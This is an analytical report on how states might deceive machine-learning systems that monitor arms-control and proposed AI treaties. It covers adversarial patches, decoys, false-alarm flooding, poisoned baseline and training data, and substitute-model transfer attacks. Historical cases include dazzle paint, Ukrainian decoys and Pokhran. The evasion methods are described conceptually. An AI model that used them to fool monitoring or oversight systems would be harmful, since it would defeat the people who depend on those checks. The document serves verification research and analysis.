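# Camouflage, Decoys and Adversarial Deception Against Machine-Learning Treaty Monitoring

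## What does an automated treaty monitor do, and how could a state mislead it?

Arms control treaties limit what states may build, test or deploy, and most include a way to check compliance. Specialists usually use "monitoring" for gathering evidence and "verification" for judging whether a party complies. For decades human analysts did nearly all of this work, using satellite photographs, intercepted signals and the other side's own reports. Satellites now return more images than analysts can look at, and intelligence agencies have begun to use machine learning for the first sorting. An automated monitor here means a machine-learning system that searches imagery, signals or records for signs of a treaty violation. The inspected state, which is the party whose compliance is being checked, may try to mislead it.

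States have long hidden weapons from each other. Adversarial machine learning, the study of how someone can make a model err by tampering with its inputs or training data, is newer. The subject now extends beyond weapons, because researchers have proposed treaties that would restrict AI development and rely on much the same monitoring methods.

### From a satellite image to an inspection

Evidence about compliance comes from declarations, national technical means and inspections. A declaration is the inspected state's own account of what it has and where. National technical means are a state's own satellites and other remote sensors, which it can use without the observed state's permission. Inspectors visit sites to compare the declaration with what is there. Another party can also demand a challenge inspection of a suspect site, whether or not the site was declared.

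The early nuclear treaties between the United States and the Soviet Union relied only on national technical means, meaning each country's own sensors, according to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023). The Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* reports that treaties since the 1980s have added data exchanges, notifications and on-site inspections, though the two countries' sensors still supplied most of the information.

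Suppose a treaty bans large undeclared data centres, and a satellite photographs an industrial district where the inspected state has declared none. Software first corrects the image for viewing angle and terrain, so that each pixel corresponds to a point on the map. An object-detection model, trained on labelled examples, then draws boxes around things that resemble cooling units, transformers or backup generators and gives each box a score. A second program performs change detection. It lines the image up with a baseline of earlier images, which record how the place normally looks, and marks differences larger than season, shadow and weather would explain.

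If the combined score passes a set threshold, the system raises an alarm and an analyst takes over. She may order more images, including some from synthetic-aperture radar (SAR), which works at night and through cloud. She compares the site with the declaration and looks for supporting evidence elsewhere, such as chip imports or a jump in electricity use. If the site still looks suspicious, her government decides whether to ask for an explanation, request an inspection or keep quiet.

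A case can drop out at any of these stages. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 90% chance that a satellite photographs the site while evidence of a violation is visible, an 80% chance that the model then flags it, a 90% chance that the analyst agrees and a 70% chance that her government obtains an inspection. The chance that inspectors arrive is then 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.7, or about 45%. The inspected state can try to lower whichever of these four probabilities is easiest to reduce, which may not be the model's.

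### Detection probability and false alarms

For any one site there are four possible outcomes.

| | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|
| **Violation at the site** | Hit | Miss |
| **No violation at the site** | False alarm | Correct rejection |

The detection probability is the chance that a real violation raises an alarm, and the false-alarm rate is the share of sites without violations that raise one. If a monitor flags 40 of 50 test sites with violations and 30 of 1,000 without, its detection probability is 80% and its false-alarm rate is 3%. Lowering the alarm threshold raises both figures, so the operator can miss fewer violations only by accepting more false alarms. The chance that a particular alarm is genuine depends on both figures and on how rare violations are.

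Both figures come from tests, and tests on ordinary images don't measure how well the model performs when a state is trying to defeat it. The detection probability then depends on the disguise as well as the software. Repeated looks also help less, because the misses are not independent. If each look at a site had an independent 80% chance of detecting a violation, three looks would all miss it only 0.8% of the time (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2). But a roof that hides a building in one image still hides it in the next, and a pattern that fools the model once will often fool it again.

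### Three aims of deception

To lower the probability that a violation is detected, the inspected state can put the prohibited object under a roof, move it at night or jam a sensor. It can also leave the object in view and disguise it as something permitted. At a 2019 colloquium of the US defence research agency DARPA, Hava Siegelmann gave the example of a tank altered so that a detection system would misclassify it as a delivery truck. The state can also use an adversarial patch, a printed or painted pattern optimised to make a model miss or misclassify the object it is on or near.

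A state may instead try to flood the monitor with false alarms to use up analysts' time. It can build decoys, which are objects, sites or signals made to be mistaken for real ones, or circulate false images. Todd Myers of the US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency said in 2019 that his colleagues could recognise AI-generated images, but that this was slow and costly and required extra imagery for corroboration. A flood can also help the state hide something, because an operator with too many alarms to check will be tempted to raise the alarm threshold, which lowers the probability of detection.

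The last aim is to corrupt the monitor's data. The political scientist Jane Vaynman notes in *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) that baseline information in arms control usually comes at least partly from the other party's initial disclosure. A state that overstates its normal activity in that disclosure can later commit violations that look like no change. If the monitoring side also trains its model on the disclosed data, the model learns the false baseline. This may be the hardest deception for the monitor's operator to notice, because testing the model against the same false records will give reassuring results.

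Concealment by itself is poor evidence of cheating. Vaynman observes that a fully compliant state still has military secrets outside the treaty and will hide them with the same roofs and jamming that a cheating state would use.

### What the inspected state may know

How well a state can deceive a monitor depends on what it knows about the monitor. During the Cold War the United States kept the abilities of its reconnaissance satellites secret, and its confidence in arms control rested partly on the Soviets not knowing when a satellite was overhead or what it could record. In 1979 American officials feared that the Soviet Union had obtained such details, and members of Congress asked whether national technical means could still verify SALT II, the strategic arms agreement then before them.

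That sort of secrecy has become harder to keep, at least for ordinary imagery. By 2020 the company Planet Labs was selling images with a resolution of 50 centimetres, and by April 2021, according to Vaynman, nearly 1,000 nanosatellites (satellites of 1 to 10 kilograms) were in orbit. A state can buy pictures of its own sites to check whether its camouflage works. It can also calculate from satellites' orbits when they will pass overhead, although the gaps between passes are getting shorter as the number of satellites grows. Less is known about national reconnaissance satellites, so a state that has fooled the commercial ones cannot be sure that it has fooled those. Public knowledge of how much is visible from orbit may also deter some violations, because a government may decide that hiding is hopeless.

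The model is probably the most closely guarded part of the monitoring chain. Researchers call an attack white-box if the attacker knows the model's inner workings and black-box if he does not. Keeping the model secret gives some protection, but the inspected state can still train a substitute on public imagery and design its disguise to fool that. The disguise may also fool the real model, an effect known as transfer.

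An inspected state can also learn from what the monitoring state does. A demand to inspect a camouflaged site shows that the camouflage failed there, which gives the monitoring state a reason not to make one. Vaynman cites work by Allison Carnegie and Austin Carson, who found that governments hesitate to disclose violations when disclosure would expose their sources. An inspected state that receives no demand therefore cannot tell whether its deception worked.

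### Why better monitoring can mean less access

Vaynman argues that better monitoring can make treaties harder to agree. She starts from a trade-off that she and Andrew Coe described in earlier work. A treaty must reveal enough for each side to catch the other cheating, but not so much that either gains a military advantage. These demands conflict because information that helps detect cheating is often also militarily useful. An inspector who confirms that a base holds no banned weapons also learns where the base is and what it looks like.

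Satellites largely avoid the trade-off. They photograph the base with or without a treaty, so a treaty that relies on them exposes nothing further. The trade-off matters more when the monitoring state needs consent for an inspection or for a sensor inside a facility. Vaynman introduces the term "demonstrable control" for the ability to limit what a tool collects and to prove that limit to the other side. A fixed camera allows a good deal of it, since both parties can check its resolution and line of sight. AI analysis allows very little, because the inspected state cannot tell what an algorithm might extract from harmless-looking readings once it combines them with other intelligence. The monitoring state could reassure the inspected state only by revealing the algorithm, which may have other military uses. Fearing espionage, the inspected state grants less access.

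Of the four technologies she assesses, she expects only AI to make agreements less likely overall. The exception is agreements that need no access, which faster image analysis should help.

The argument is theoretical and concerns tools that no treaty had yet adopted. Vaynman accepts that there is often too little data to say which of the opposing effects is larger. Her closest historical case is the Open Skies Treaty, which allowed agreed reconnaissance flights over other parties' territory. The United States left it in November 2020 after a debate in which critics claimed that Russia was using the flights to study American infrastructure. Many experts doubted the claim. Still, if crewed flights with jointly approved sensors provoked such fears, a secret algorithm would presumably provoke more.

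As one remedy, she suggests that rival states develop the monitoring software together, so that both understand its limits. But a state that intends to cheat would then have a copy of the model and could test deceptions against it for as long as it liked, which turns the black-box problem into a white-box one. Keeping the model secret makes evasion harder but also makes states less likely to grant access, and no choice of software removes that conflict.

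### Which concealment treaties forbid

Governments have also tried to limit deception by law. The United States and the Soviet Union signed two agreements in Moscow on 26 May 1972 that relied on national technical means for verification. Article XII of the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, reproduced in the University of Minnesota Human Rights Library's *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems*, barred each party from interfering with the other's national technical means or using "deliberate concealment measures" that impede verification by them. The article did not require changes to current construction, assembly, conversion or overhaul practices, so a shipyard that had always worked under cover could continue to do so.

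Article V of the SALT I Interim Agreement, the companion agreement on offensive missiles, repeats these rules almost word for word. The Aerospace Corporation's *Interim Agreement* (2021) prints it with the delegations' statements from the talks. Six days before the signing, the American delegation stressed Article V's importance for submarines at berth or fitting out. This statement was unilateral, so it recorded what the United States wanted the clause to mean and did not bind the Soviet Union.

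SALT II, signed in 1979, limited properties of missiles that a photograph could not show even when the missile was in plain view. Under the agreed statements in the American Presidency Project's *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms*, a missile counted as a new type if, for instance, its launch-weight or throw-weight (roughly, the weight of its payload) differed by more than 5% from that of existing missiles. The parties also capped how many times a missile could perform the manoeuvre for releasing a warhead in a test, whether or not it released one.

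Much of the evidence about whether missiles complied with SALT II's limits came from telemetry, the measurements a missile radios to the ground during a test flight. The Soviet Union encrypted some of its telemetry, and American officials objected that this hid values on which the limits depended. The treaty allowed encryption except where it impeded verification, but the two governments continued to disagree about which encrypted transmissions did so. The United States never ratified the treaty, but Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty II Treaty (1979)* records that Presidents Carter and Reagan agreed to observe it as long as the Soviet Union did.

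The 1991 START treaty was much stricter. It banned any practice that denied full access to telemetry, with limited exceptions, and required the parties to hand over the tapes and the data needed to interpret them after every test flight, according to a State Department summary quoted in the Heritage Foundation's *New START*, which criticises the later treaty. New START, signed in 2010, loosened the rules again. The parties exchanged telemetry by mutual agreement, on a parity basis and in amounts they had to negotiate, according to the text in the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *New START Treaty*.

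New START's ban on physical concealment dropped the word "deliberate", so an accuser no longer had to show intent. The ban expressly covered test ranges, but it did not apply to cover and concealment practices at bases for intercontinental missiles or to environmental shelters for the weapons.

These clauses fit hiding a violation much better than the other two aims. None mentions decoys or false data. A state accused of flooding a monitor with dummy sites could answer that it had concealed nothing, and the accuser would have to argue that the dummies interfered with national technical means.

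All five agreements have lapsed or never entered into force. The Interim Agreement had a five-year term, and the United States withdrew from the ABM Treaty in June 2002, according to Atomic Archive's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972)*. New START had a ten-year term that could be extended once by up to five years, and the encyclopedia entry *New START* gives its expiry date as 5 February 2026.

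### Where AI agreements stand

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025) contains a draft treaty written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for a halt to the development of superhuman AI. Article X of the draft repeats the ABM Treaty's bans on interference and deliberate concealment, but omits the sentence that protected existing construction practices. Data centres are usually plain, windowless buildings, so negotiators would probably have to replace that sentence or argue over whether an ordinary roof is a concealment measure.

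Vaynman reports that states have generally taken "national technical means" to mean satellites, but the draft by Scher and colleagues also includes cyber and signals collection. Read literally, its ban on interference might then prohibit ordinary computer security.

Under the same article, a party may request a challenge inspection, and the host must open the site within 24 hours of the request. In the meantime, officials may watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it. Each party would face at most 20 such inspections a year. Each inspection needs the consensus of an Executive Council whose initial members are the United States and China, so on this wording either could block an inspection of its own territory.

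It is unclear how much satellites could contribute. The draft requires monitoring of any cluster with more computing capacity than 16 Nvidia H100 AI chips (16 H100-equivalents). Sixteen such chips cost about $500,000 in 2025 and fit easily into an office. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) rates national technical means as capable of finding large AI infrastructure and odd patterns in energy use or hardware imports, but as weak against software-level violations and concerted concealment. Scher and colleagues accept that remote sensing would miss some dangerous violations, and add protection and asylum for whistleblowers.

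No AI agreement with binding international verification appears to be in force as of October 2026. Scher and colleagues wrote that the political will for the agreement they proposed did not yet exist. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues judge that states could not at present verify rules on the computations inside data centres, but could after about five years of serious effort. This would require special hardware at the sites and a jointly verified facility that checks the records without exposing them. The design addresses the conflict between transparency and security, but it needs the inspected state's cooperation from the start. They think unilateral methods can show in broad terms how a country is investing in chips and electric power, but are of little use for establishing what the chips compute.

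## What has military camouflage achieved against sensors and algorithms?

No state has yet had to hide a data centre from an AI treaty's monitors, so most of the evidence on how well disguise works comes from war. Despite the long use of camouflage, this evidence is limited, because armies usually record what a disguise was meant to do and seldom compare disguised objects with undisguised ones under the same conditions.

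An object's signature is everything a sensor can detect about it, such as its appearance, heat, radar echo or radio emissions. One kind of camouflage reduces this signature. At the start of the First World War, for example, many warships were painted plain grey to stand out less against sea and sky. But a ship's background changes with the light and the weather, and *Blodgett's (1919) “Ship camouflage” 105 years on* (Meese and Strong, 2025) calls it impossible to keep a ship consistently invisible with paint.

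Camouflage can also leave an object visible but break up its shape, so that an observer misjudges what it is or where it is going. The dazzle painting used on thousands of ships from 1917 worked this way. Another method is to display a false object, as the Allies did in 1944 with dummy landing craft on the English coast. These methods fail in different ways. A net that matches the surrounding trees in a photograph may still appear warm in a thermal image, and an unusual paint scheme loses its value once observers have learned to recognize it. A dummy has to withstand closer inspection, often by someone who has noticed that it never moves.

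### Dazzle painting

In the First World War, Britain painted more than 4,000 merchant ships and about 400 naval vessels in high-contrast geometric shapes, a scheme known as dazzle painting. The patterns were meant to mislead submarine commanders, who had to estimate a ship's course and speed to aim a torpedo at its future position. Norman Wilkinson, the marine artist who ran the British programme, did not expect the patterns to make ships harder to see.

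Raven's *The Development of Naval Camouflage 1914* reprints several reports from sailors who were impressed by the painted ships they met. In October 1917 an officer aboard HMS Mischief watched a convoy of eight ships leave the Firth of Clyde and thought that a dazzle-painted ship in the line was on a different course from the rest, although it was on the same one. He called the other officers, and they could not agree on its course to within four compass points, or 45°.

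In April 1918 the Admiralty's leadership thought it hardly possible to say whether dazzle worked in war conditions, so it appointed a small committee that included the Director of Statistics, according to warshipsresearch's *British Committee of Dazzle-Painting appointed in April 1918* (2026). The committee finished its report on 31 July. The Admiralty's figures for that year were mixed. Submarines attacked 1.47% of sailings by dazzle ships and 1.12% of sailings by other ships. Among torpedoed ships, 43% of the dazzle ships sank, compared with 54% of the others. But 38% of the dazzle ships were over 5,000 tons, compared with 13% of the rest. Large ships may attract more attacks and survive more hits, so size alone could explain both differences.

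Raven records that the Admiralty found "no definitive case on material grounds" for a benefit from dazzle paint, though it valued the effect on crews' morale and noted that the paint was cheap. The US Navy was sure that dazzle had helped. Its supporters often pointed out that only 1% of American ships painted with dazzle had sunk, but Meese and Strong note that nobody compared them with ships without it.

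Leo Blodgett, a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, ran the first quantitative experiment for his bachelor's thesis in 1919. Six observers looked through a periscope at painted model ships on a belt that stood in for the sea, and turned a dial to show which way they thought each ship was heading. Blodgett varied the sky, the lighting and an artificial fog. He reported errors of up to about 60° across 12 designs, and almost none for ships in plain grey or black.

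Meese and Strong rechecked Blodgett's tables and found several faults. Blodgett had made arithmetic mistakes, and he had said so little about how he tested the plain ships that they set that comparison aside. He had also averaged the size of the errors, ignoring their direction. By his method, an observer who errs 20° one way and then 20° the other has an average error of 20°, even though the paint has not shifted her judgement either way overall.

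Taking the ship's direction into account made it possible to separate two causes of error. Observers tended to see any ship as travelling more nearly parallel to the horizon than it was. A pattern that shrinks towards the bow, as a row of windows shrinks into the distance, also makes the bow seem to turn away from the viewer. The two errors add together when the ship is heading partly towards the observer and partly cancel when it is heading partly away. In the corrected data, the average error was 31.4° for approaching ships and 18.0° for receding ones. If *h* is the error towards the horizon and *w* is the error from the paint, then *h* + *w* = 31.4 and *h* − *w* = 18.0, which gives an *h* of 24.7° and a *w* of 6.7°. Excluding one design that seemed to lack the shrinking pattern raises *w* to 7.2°.

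Meese and Strong tested whether the larger error depended on the paint by editing photographs of Blodgett's models so that the ships appeared plain grey. New participants judged both versions, and the pull towards the horizon occurred with or without dazzle.

Lovell, Sharman and Meese had already found the same two errors in an online experiment, reported in *Dazzle camouflage* (2024). Sixteen people judged the heading of a computer model of the liner Mauretania, drawn as if 750 metres away, in grey or in one of five patterns. Their judgements were pulled about 30° towards the horizon, and less so in people with more experience. A regular grid of circles, drawn as if receding, turned the apparent heading by about 10°. In simulated torpedo attacks, this second distortion seemed to protect a ship only if the ship was fast and the submarine commander made little horizon error. On some headings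 the paint cancelled part of the commander's horizon error and so helped him aim.

Dazzle therefore had some effect, but far less than Blodgett thought. The sailors probably misjudged painted ships badly, but they probably would have misjudged many grey ones too. The patterns may have made estimates more erratic without shifting their average, but no one has tested this systematically. Tests of camouflage against automated monitors can repeat Blodgett's mistake. Knowing that a model misses 80% of camouflaged buildings reveals little about the camouflage's effect unless someone has also run the same model on the same buildings without it.

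### Dummy forces in 1944 and Kosovo

Before the Normandy landings of June 1944, the Allies tried to persuade Germany that the main invasion would come further east, near Calais. They invented an army group in south-east England under a real and famous general, George Patton. They placed dummy landing craft in harbours and rivers, radio operators imitated the traffic of divisions that did not exist, and double agents sent matching reports to Berlin. Germany kept strong forces near Calais for weeks after the landings. Many historians give the agents and the radio traffic more credit than the dummies, because few German aircraft got through to photograph them.

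*The Future of Deception in War* (Ryan and Singer, 2025) describes a rule named after R. V. Jones, a British scientific intelligence officer in the Second World War. Deception becomes harder as the victim gains more channels of information, but more believable as the deceiver controls more of them. The rule fits the Allied deception of 1944, when the Allies controlled the German spy network in Britain and much of what German aircraft could see.

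NATO's 1999 air campaign over Kosovo shows how hard it is to find out afterwards whether decoys worked. Yugoslav forces set out dummy tanks, and NATO aircraft hit some of them. In September 1999, NATO said it had struck 93 real tanks. In May 2000, Newsweek reported that a US Air Force team searching on the ground had found only 14 destroyed tanks. Defenders of the higher figure replied that it also drew on cockpit video, satellite images and witnesses, and that the Yugoslav army had taken wrecks away. The gap between the two counts does not measure how many decoys succeeded, because some of it could reflect missed shots, double counting or wrecks removed before the team arrived.

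### Paint, tyres and mannequins in Ukraine

The war in Ukraine has produced many deceptions aimed at software but hardly any measurements of their effects. Decoy drones are the best documented of these deceptions. An article in War on the Rocks, by a veteran of the fighting at Pokrovsk who now runs a decoy company, describes the unarmed foam and wooden drones that Russia has mixed into its attacks since 2024. Each carries a Luneburg lens, which reflects radar so strongly that a small drone resembles a larger, armed one. According to press reports, decoys made up half of some swarms. They cost less than $10,000 each, while a Western interceptor missile costs from several hundred thousand to several million dollars. Ukraine's response, which included building interceptor drones for about $2,500, is evidence that the decoys had an effect.

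That is evidence of an effect on air defence budgets, but the author calls any effect on automated classifiers his "proposal, not an observed result". He also finds decoys less economical on the ground, where a high-end inflatable armoured vehicle costs $10,000 to $100,000 and an attack drone can cost $400 without its sensor and explosive. The decoy is then worth its price only if it saves a real vehicle or opens a route for troops.

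On airfields, both sides have used inflatable aircraft, and Russia has painted the outlines of aircraft on the tarmac. A painted outline has no height, so it casts no shadow and radar can't distinguish it from the ground around it. It could fool someone with a single overhead photograph, but a monitor that also had radar images should easily dismiss it. There seem to be no published figures on how often either kind of decoy worked.

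Pictures from 2023 showed tyres laid across the wings of Russian bombers, which puzzled observers at the time. RFE/RL's *Zebra Trucks* recounts that Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, explained them publicly the following year by saying that many computer-vision models have difficulty recognising an aircraft in a satellite image when there are tyres on its wings. This difficulty would also affect a missile that finds its target by matching sensor images with a stored one. Moore had reason to know, given her position, but her remark about "many models" included neither a detection probability nor a comparison with bare wings.

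*Russian Trucks Get 'Dazzle' Paint To Throw Off AI-Enabled Drones* (Newdick, 2026) reported that Russian trucks had appeared with black-and-white stripes by 1 June 2026. Ukraine was stepping up drone attacks at the time on supply vehicles up to 200 kilometres behind the front. One of its drones, the American-made Hornet, reportedly uses AI to flag vehicles for an operator to choose from. A spokesman for Brave1, a Ukrainian defence-technology initiative, told RFE/RL that a human always authorises the strike.

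Todd Humphreys, an aerospace and AI researcher at the University of Texas, thinks the paint may work better than many people realise. A model learns from labelled pictures, and a striped lorry resembles none of them. UT Austin Radionavigation Lab's *Machine Vision Arms Race Continues in Ukraine* (2026) calls this weakness brittleness, meaning that a model often relies on very specific features and fails when they are missing. The operator could train a looser detector, but Geert De Cubber of Belgium's military academy told RFE/RL that armies avoid this because a model trained on military buses should not also detect school buses. Humphreys expects any one pattern to work only briefly, because Ukraine can retrain its models on pictures of the new paint. Russia can then change the pattern, and a lorry with black-and-white swirls has already appeared.

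Others doubt that the stripes do anything. UNIAN's *Камуфляж "под зебру" может обмануть украинские дроны* reports Ukrainian analysts' view that dazzle was meant for optical rangefinders and large, distant ships, and makes almost no sense against machine vision. That is a fair objection to the comparison with 1917, but Humphreys's argument doesn't depend on the comparison, because he thinks any unfamiliar pattern might work, whether or not it distorts perspective. The Ukrainian publication Defence Express, quoted in Vesti.bg's *Тактика от 100 години*, raises the more damaging objection that a human operator would probably ignore the stripes, and might not even notice them through a thermal camera. An expert quoted in RUSI's *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in ‘zebra’ camouflage* (2026) thinks the result depends on the software, the sensors and whether the paint also reduces heat.

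None of these experts offers a measurement of the paint's effect. That would require knowing how many striped and plain trucks used the same roads, and how many of each the drones hit. The monitoring group Tochnyi located 130 strikes on Russian supply vehicles in May 2026, according to Vesti.bg, but that total cannot show whether the paint protected anyone.

UNN's November 2026 report *Russians have begun placing soldier mannequins in the temporarily occupied territories* describes uniformed dummies with mock machine guns, placed on pickup trucks and in roadside dugouts. They imitate the mobile teams that shoot down drones. UNN thinks they are probably meant to distract drones that use machine vision, but says there is no reliable data on whether they succeed. Retraining may help less here than it does against stripes, because a well-made mannequin has the same shape the model learned to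 label as a soldier. The model may need heat or movement data to tell a mannequin from a soldier.

### Chinese plans for deceiving military AI

Chinese military writers have gone beyond improvised paint and tyres to treat an opponent's AI itself as a target. Defense One's *To China's war planners, AI is just another thing to deceive* summarises a plan in PLA Daily, the newspaper of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), for attacking data, algorithms and computing power together.

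Attacks on data include corrupting the opponent's training data and altering what its sensors record. Coatings and emitters could give one vehicle the radar, heat and visual signature of another, and even its engine vibration. Proposed attacks on algorithms use crafted inputs and manoeuvres that depart from the patterns a model has learned. Computing power is vulnerable to physical and cyber attacks on data centres, and a flood of electromagnetic noise could keep scarce processors busy, much as decoys could use up a treaty's inspections.

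The PLA also prepares its own forces for enemy deception. In August 2023 an air force drone regiment added false targets to its training, and PLA Daily has warned commanders against depending too much on their own AI. Ryan and Singer note that Chinese doctrine makes commanders personally responsible for deception plans, which Western armies tend to leave to staff officers.

Defense One's most striking example is an exercise at the Zhurihe training ground, where the Red side set out decoy guns and imitated the signatures of troops. The Blue side, using AI-assisted targeting, fired on the decoys, revealing its own positions, and Red destroyed more than half of Blue's firing units. The account comes from the winning Red commander. It does not separate the software's errors from those of Blue's officers or ordinary sensors, so it is poor evidence of how much AI made the deception easier.

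Companies sell equipment for deceiving both sensors and algorithms. Huaqin Technology markets camouflage that works against radar, infrared and visual sensors together, and JX Gauss advertises full-size inflatable radar vehicles with remote-controlled moving parts. Chengdu M&S Electronics lists equipment that generates false radar targets. RealAI offers a program that automatically writes test cases to fool a model. The company sells it for defence, but Defense One observes that the same skill helps in attacking someone else's model. A state could buy much of what it needed from such companies, but Defense One cites no independent tests of how well any of these products work.

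### How far war is a guide to treaty monitoring

A wartime decoy succeeds if an enemy wastes a missile on it or is distracted for a few minutes. A prohibited data centre would have to stay hidden for years while its owner built, supplied and ran it. If a hidden site has a 1% chance of being detected in any week, it has a 99% chance of staying hidden for one week, but only about a 7% chance (0.99²⁶⁰) of staying hidden for five years, or 260 weeks. The real five-year chance would be somewhat higher because repeated observations of the same roof are not independent. However, other states' new sensors, staff who change jobs and suppliers' invoices could also expose the site.

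Military planners know that a deception becomes harder to sustain over time. They are taught to delay the acts that would expose it for as long as possible, a maxim of American deception doctrine that Ryan and Singer trace to a 1981 CIA study. A state that runs a forbidden data centre cannot delay those acts, because it commits the violation every day. It also cannot control the monitor's sources of information as the Allies controlled Germany's in 1944. It writes its own declaration and guards its own territory, but it does not control foreign satellites, chip manufacturers' sales records or defectors.

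The monitoring state can also keep its satellite images and search them again with each better model, so a hidden site's disguise has to work against future models as well as current ones. A truck's paint only has to defeat the model on today's drone, because the truck may be somewhere else by next month.

Other differences favour the inspected state. It can take its time, choose the location and put the activity inside a permanent building, all without coming under fire. Operators of a battlefield model may learn from drone video or a captured wreck that a target was false, and they can retrain the model on that example. A treaty monitor gets that kind of correction only when an inspector visits or an informant talks, so it may go on missing a disguise for years. An army that fires on mere suspicion also uses up only a drone, while a government that demands an inspection on the same evidence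 risks public embarrassment.

Humphreys notes that people easily see through striped paint, and the Ukrainian operator looks at the target before the drone attacks. In treaty monitoring, however, software screens the images first, and an analyst may see only those it flags. Paint that would look absurd to the analyst could still hide a building if it kept the software's score below the alarm threshold.

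## How have states hidden weapons programmes?

Secret weapons programmes are a better guide than wartime deception to how a state might hide a data centre. The best-documented cases are nuclear and biological. In most of them, satellites photographed the site, but analysts either did not study the pictures in time or could not tell what the buildings were for.

### India's nuclear tests at Pokhran

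In 1998 India hid its preparations for underground nuclear tests at Pokhran, in the Rajasthan desert. The site was already known, because India had tested a device there in 1974. India was not breaking an agreement, since it had joined neither the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which bars most states from acquiring nuclear weapons, nor the 1996 treaty banning nuclear tests. But it had reason to expect foreign pressure if anyone saw the preparations.

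American satellites had photographed similar preparations in late 1995. Declassified emails published by the National Security Archive in Burr (2013) show how hard the pictures were to read. The cables that would carry measurements from the test shaft seemed to change shape from day to day, perhaps only because the satellite photographed them from different angles, and one sender called the evidence "clear as mud". The American ambassador still showed a satellite photograph to the Indian prime minister's principal secretary and warned against a test. India did not test then, and many observers credited the warning, although the prime minister may have let his scientists prepare without ever deciding to go ahead.

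The photograph also helped India work out which signs the American analysts relied on. *Denial and Deception in the Indian Nuclear Test* (Clark, 2021) describes how crews worked at night in 1998 and returned heavy equipment to its usual parking places by dawn. They covered the shafts with netting and the cables with sand and plants. Scientists travelled in small groups under false names and wore army fatigues at the site so that they would look like maintenance troops in photographs. Outlook India's *Cache Of Plutonium* adds that the trenches for the tests already existed, and that the army regularly dug more to confuse observers.

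The same article reports that the scientists worked with India's space agency to plot the paths of American satellites. According to the Associated Press (1998), US officials came to believe that suspicious work stopped whenever one passed over. Thomson (1998), in *India evaded sypsats?*, used public data on the orbits of three optical and two radar satellites to check whether this was feasible. He calculated when each was high enough above Pokhran's horizon to be useful. Between 6 and 11 May he found gaps in coverage of about three to eight hours, generally two a day. The first explosions came 1.75 hours after one satellite's pass and 2.5 hours before the next.

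India therefore had time to work unobserved, at least by those five satellites. The timing of the explosions is weaker evidence that India planned around the satellites. The gaps in Thomson's list add up to about half the period, so a test at a random moment would have had a roughly even chance of falling in one. The weather may also have helped. George Tenet, the director of the CIA, told Congress that India had chosen a season of sandstorms, which block optical satellites and erase tyre tracks. Thomson pointed out that this claim needed checking against local weather records.

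Washington did not discover India's preparations in time to act. Outlook India dates the prime minister's final approval to the second week of April, so the last phase of work stayed hidden for about four weeks, until India exploded the devices on 11 May.

Tenet gave a retired admiral, David Jeremiah, ten days to review the failure. When asked how much of it was an American failure and how much an Indian success, Jeremiah answered "About equal". Only one analyst had regularly covered the site. When Jeremiah's team assigned ten analysts to the evidence for about five days, they could piece together signs that something might be happening. But similar activity had gone on there for years, and it was hard to say what was unusual about the final days. This may explain why two accounts of the images differ. CBS News reported that imagery specialists at first thought the recent activity looked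 routine, while Burr writes that the images could have given a warning if anyone had analysed them in time.

Jeremiah also blamed officials' shared assumption that India's new government would behave as Western politicians might, and would not risk economic sanctions to keep an election promise about nuclear weapons. *U.S. Intelligence and the Indian Bomb* (Richelson, 2006) describes a CIA paper of 13 April 1998 that suggested no change in India's nuclear policy was imminent. Indian diplomats encouraged this belief by denying that any test was planned.

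Best (1998) reports in *U.S. Intelligence and India's Nuclear Tests* that the review recommended bringing in outside experts to challenge analysts' assumptions and coordinating the agencies that collect different types of intelligence. Jeremiah also wanted to correct the imbalance between the number of images satellites collected and the number analysts could read. Machine learning might help with that backlog, but it would not have changed anyone's opinion of what the Indian government intended.

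One popular part of the story is doubtful. Clark writes that India drew satellites away from Pokhran by faking preparations for a missile launch on its east coast. When a reporter asked Jeremiah about this, he said he would not give the report much credence.

### Syria's reactor at al-Kibar

As a member of the NPT, Syria had to declare its nuclear facilities to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) for inspection. But from about 2001 it built an undeclared reactor in a desert canyon near the Euphrates. In *Background Briefing with Senior U.S. Officials on Syria's Covert Nuclear Reactor* (2008), American intelligence officials told reporters that North Korea had helped to build the reactor, which resembled North Korea's own plutonium-producing reactor at Yongbyon.

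The builders finished the main hall and then added thin outer walls and a light false roof, so that from above the hall no longer had the outline of the Yongbyon building. The canyon and an earth mound blocked the view from the ground. The officials said a reactor would normally have a massive electrical supply, large ventilation equipment and, most importantly, a cooling system, and none of these was visible on the building.

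The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Syrian Arab Republic* (2011) describes how Syria hid parts of a suspected nuclear reactor. Syria had put a considerable part of the building below ground and buried its high-voltage electrical equipment. Pipes brought water from a river and returned it downstream, and the IAEA calculated that the pumps could cool a 25-megawatt (thermal) reactor.

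American agencies had noticed contacts between North Korean nuclear specialists and Syrian officials by 2001. By 2003 they judged that the two countries' joint work was probably nuclear, but they did not know where it was. In 2005 they received indications of a joint project in the Dayr az Zawr region, searched satellite images of the area and found a large unidentified building. They then looked through older images to see how it was built, but the only good ones showed the exterior already complete.

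In the spring of 2007, the United States acquired dozens of photographs taken with hand-held cameras inside and outside the building. Some showed the steel liner of the reactor vessel and the pattern of tubes for fuel and control rods. Analysts compared the windows, doors and holes in the walls with those in the satellite images. They traced a ventilation duct through the interior photographs to a window, then found the same duct coming out of that window in the satellite images. The officials refused to say who had supplied the photographs.

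By then the reactor had been under construction for about six years and was within months of being able to operate. Even the interior photographs did not settle what it was for. American agencies had high confidence that the building was a reactor, but only low confidence that it was for weapons, because they had not found a plant for extracting plutonium from its fuel. They believed it was for weapons mainly because they could think of no other use for it.

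Israel bombed the building on 6 September 2007. Syria covered the ruins with tarpaulins, did much of the clearing at night, blew up the remains on 10 October and buried the debris by the end of the month. The demolition partly backfired by exposing the heavy concrete structures around the reactor, which matched the photographs.

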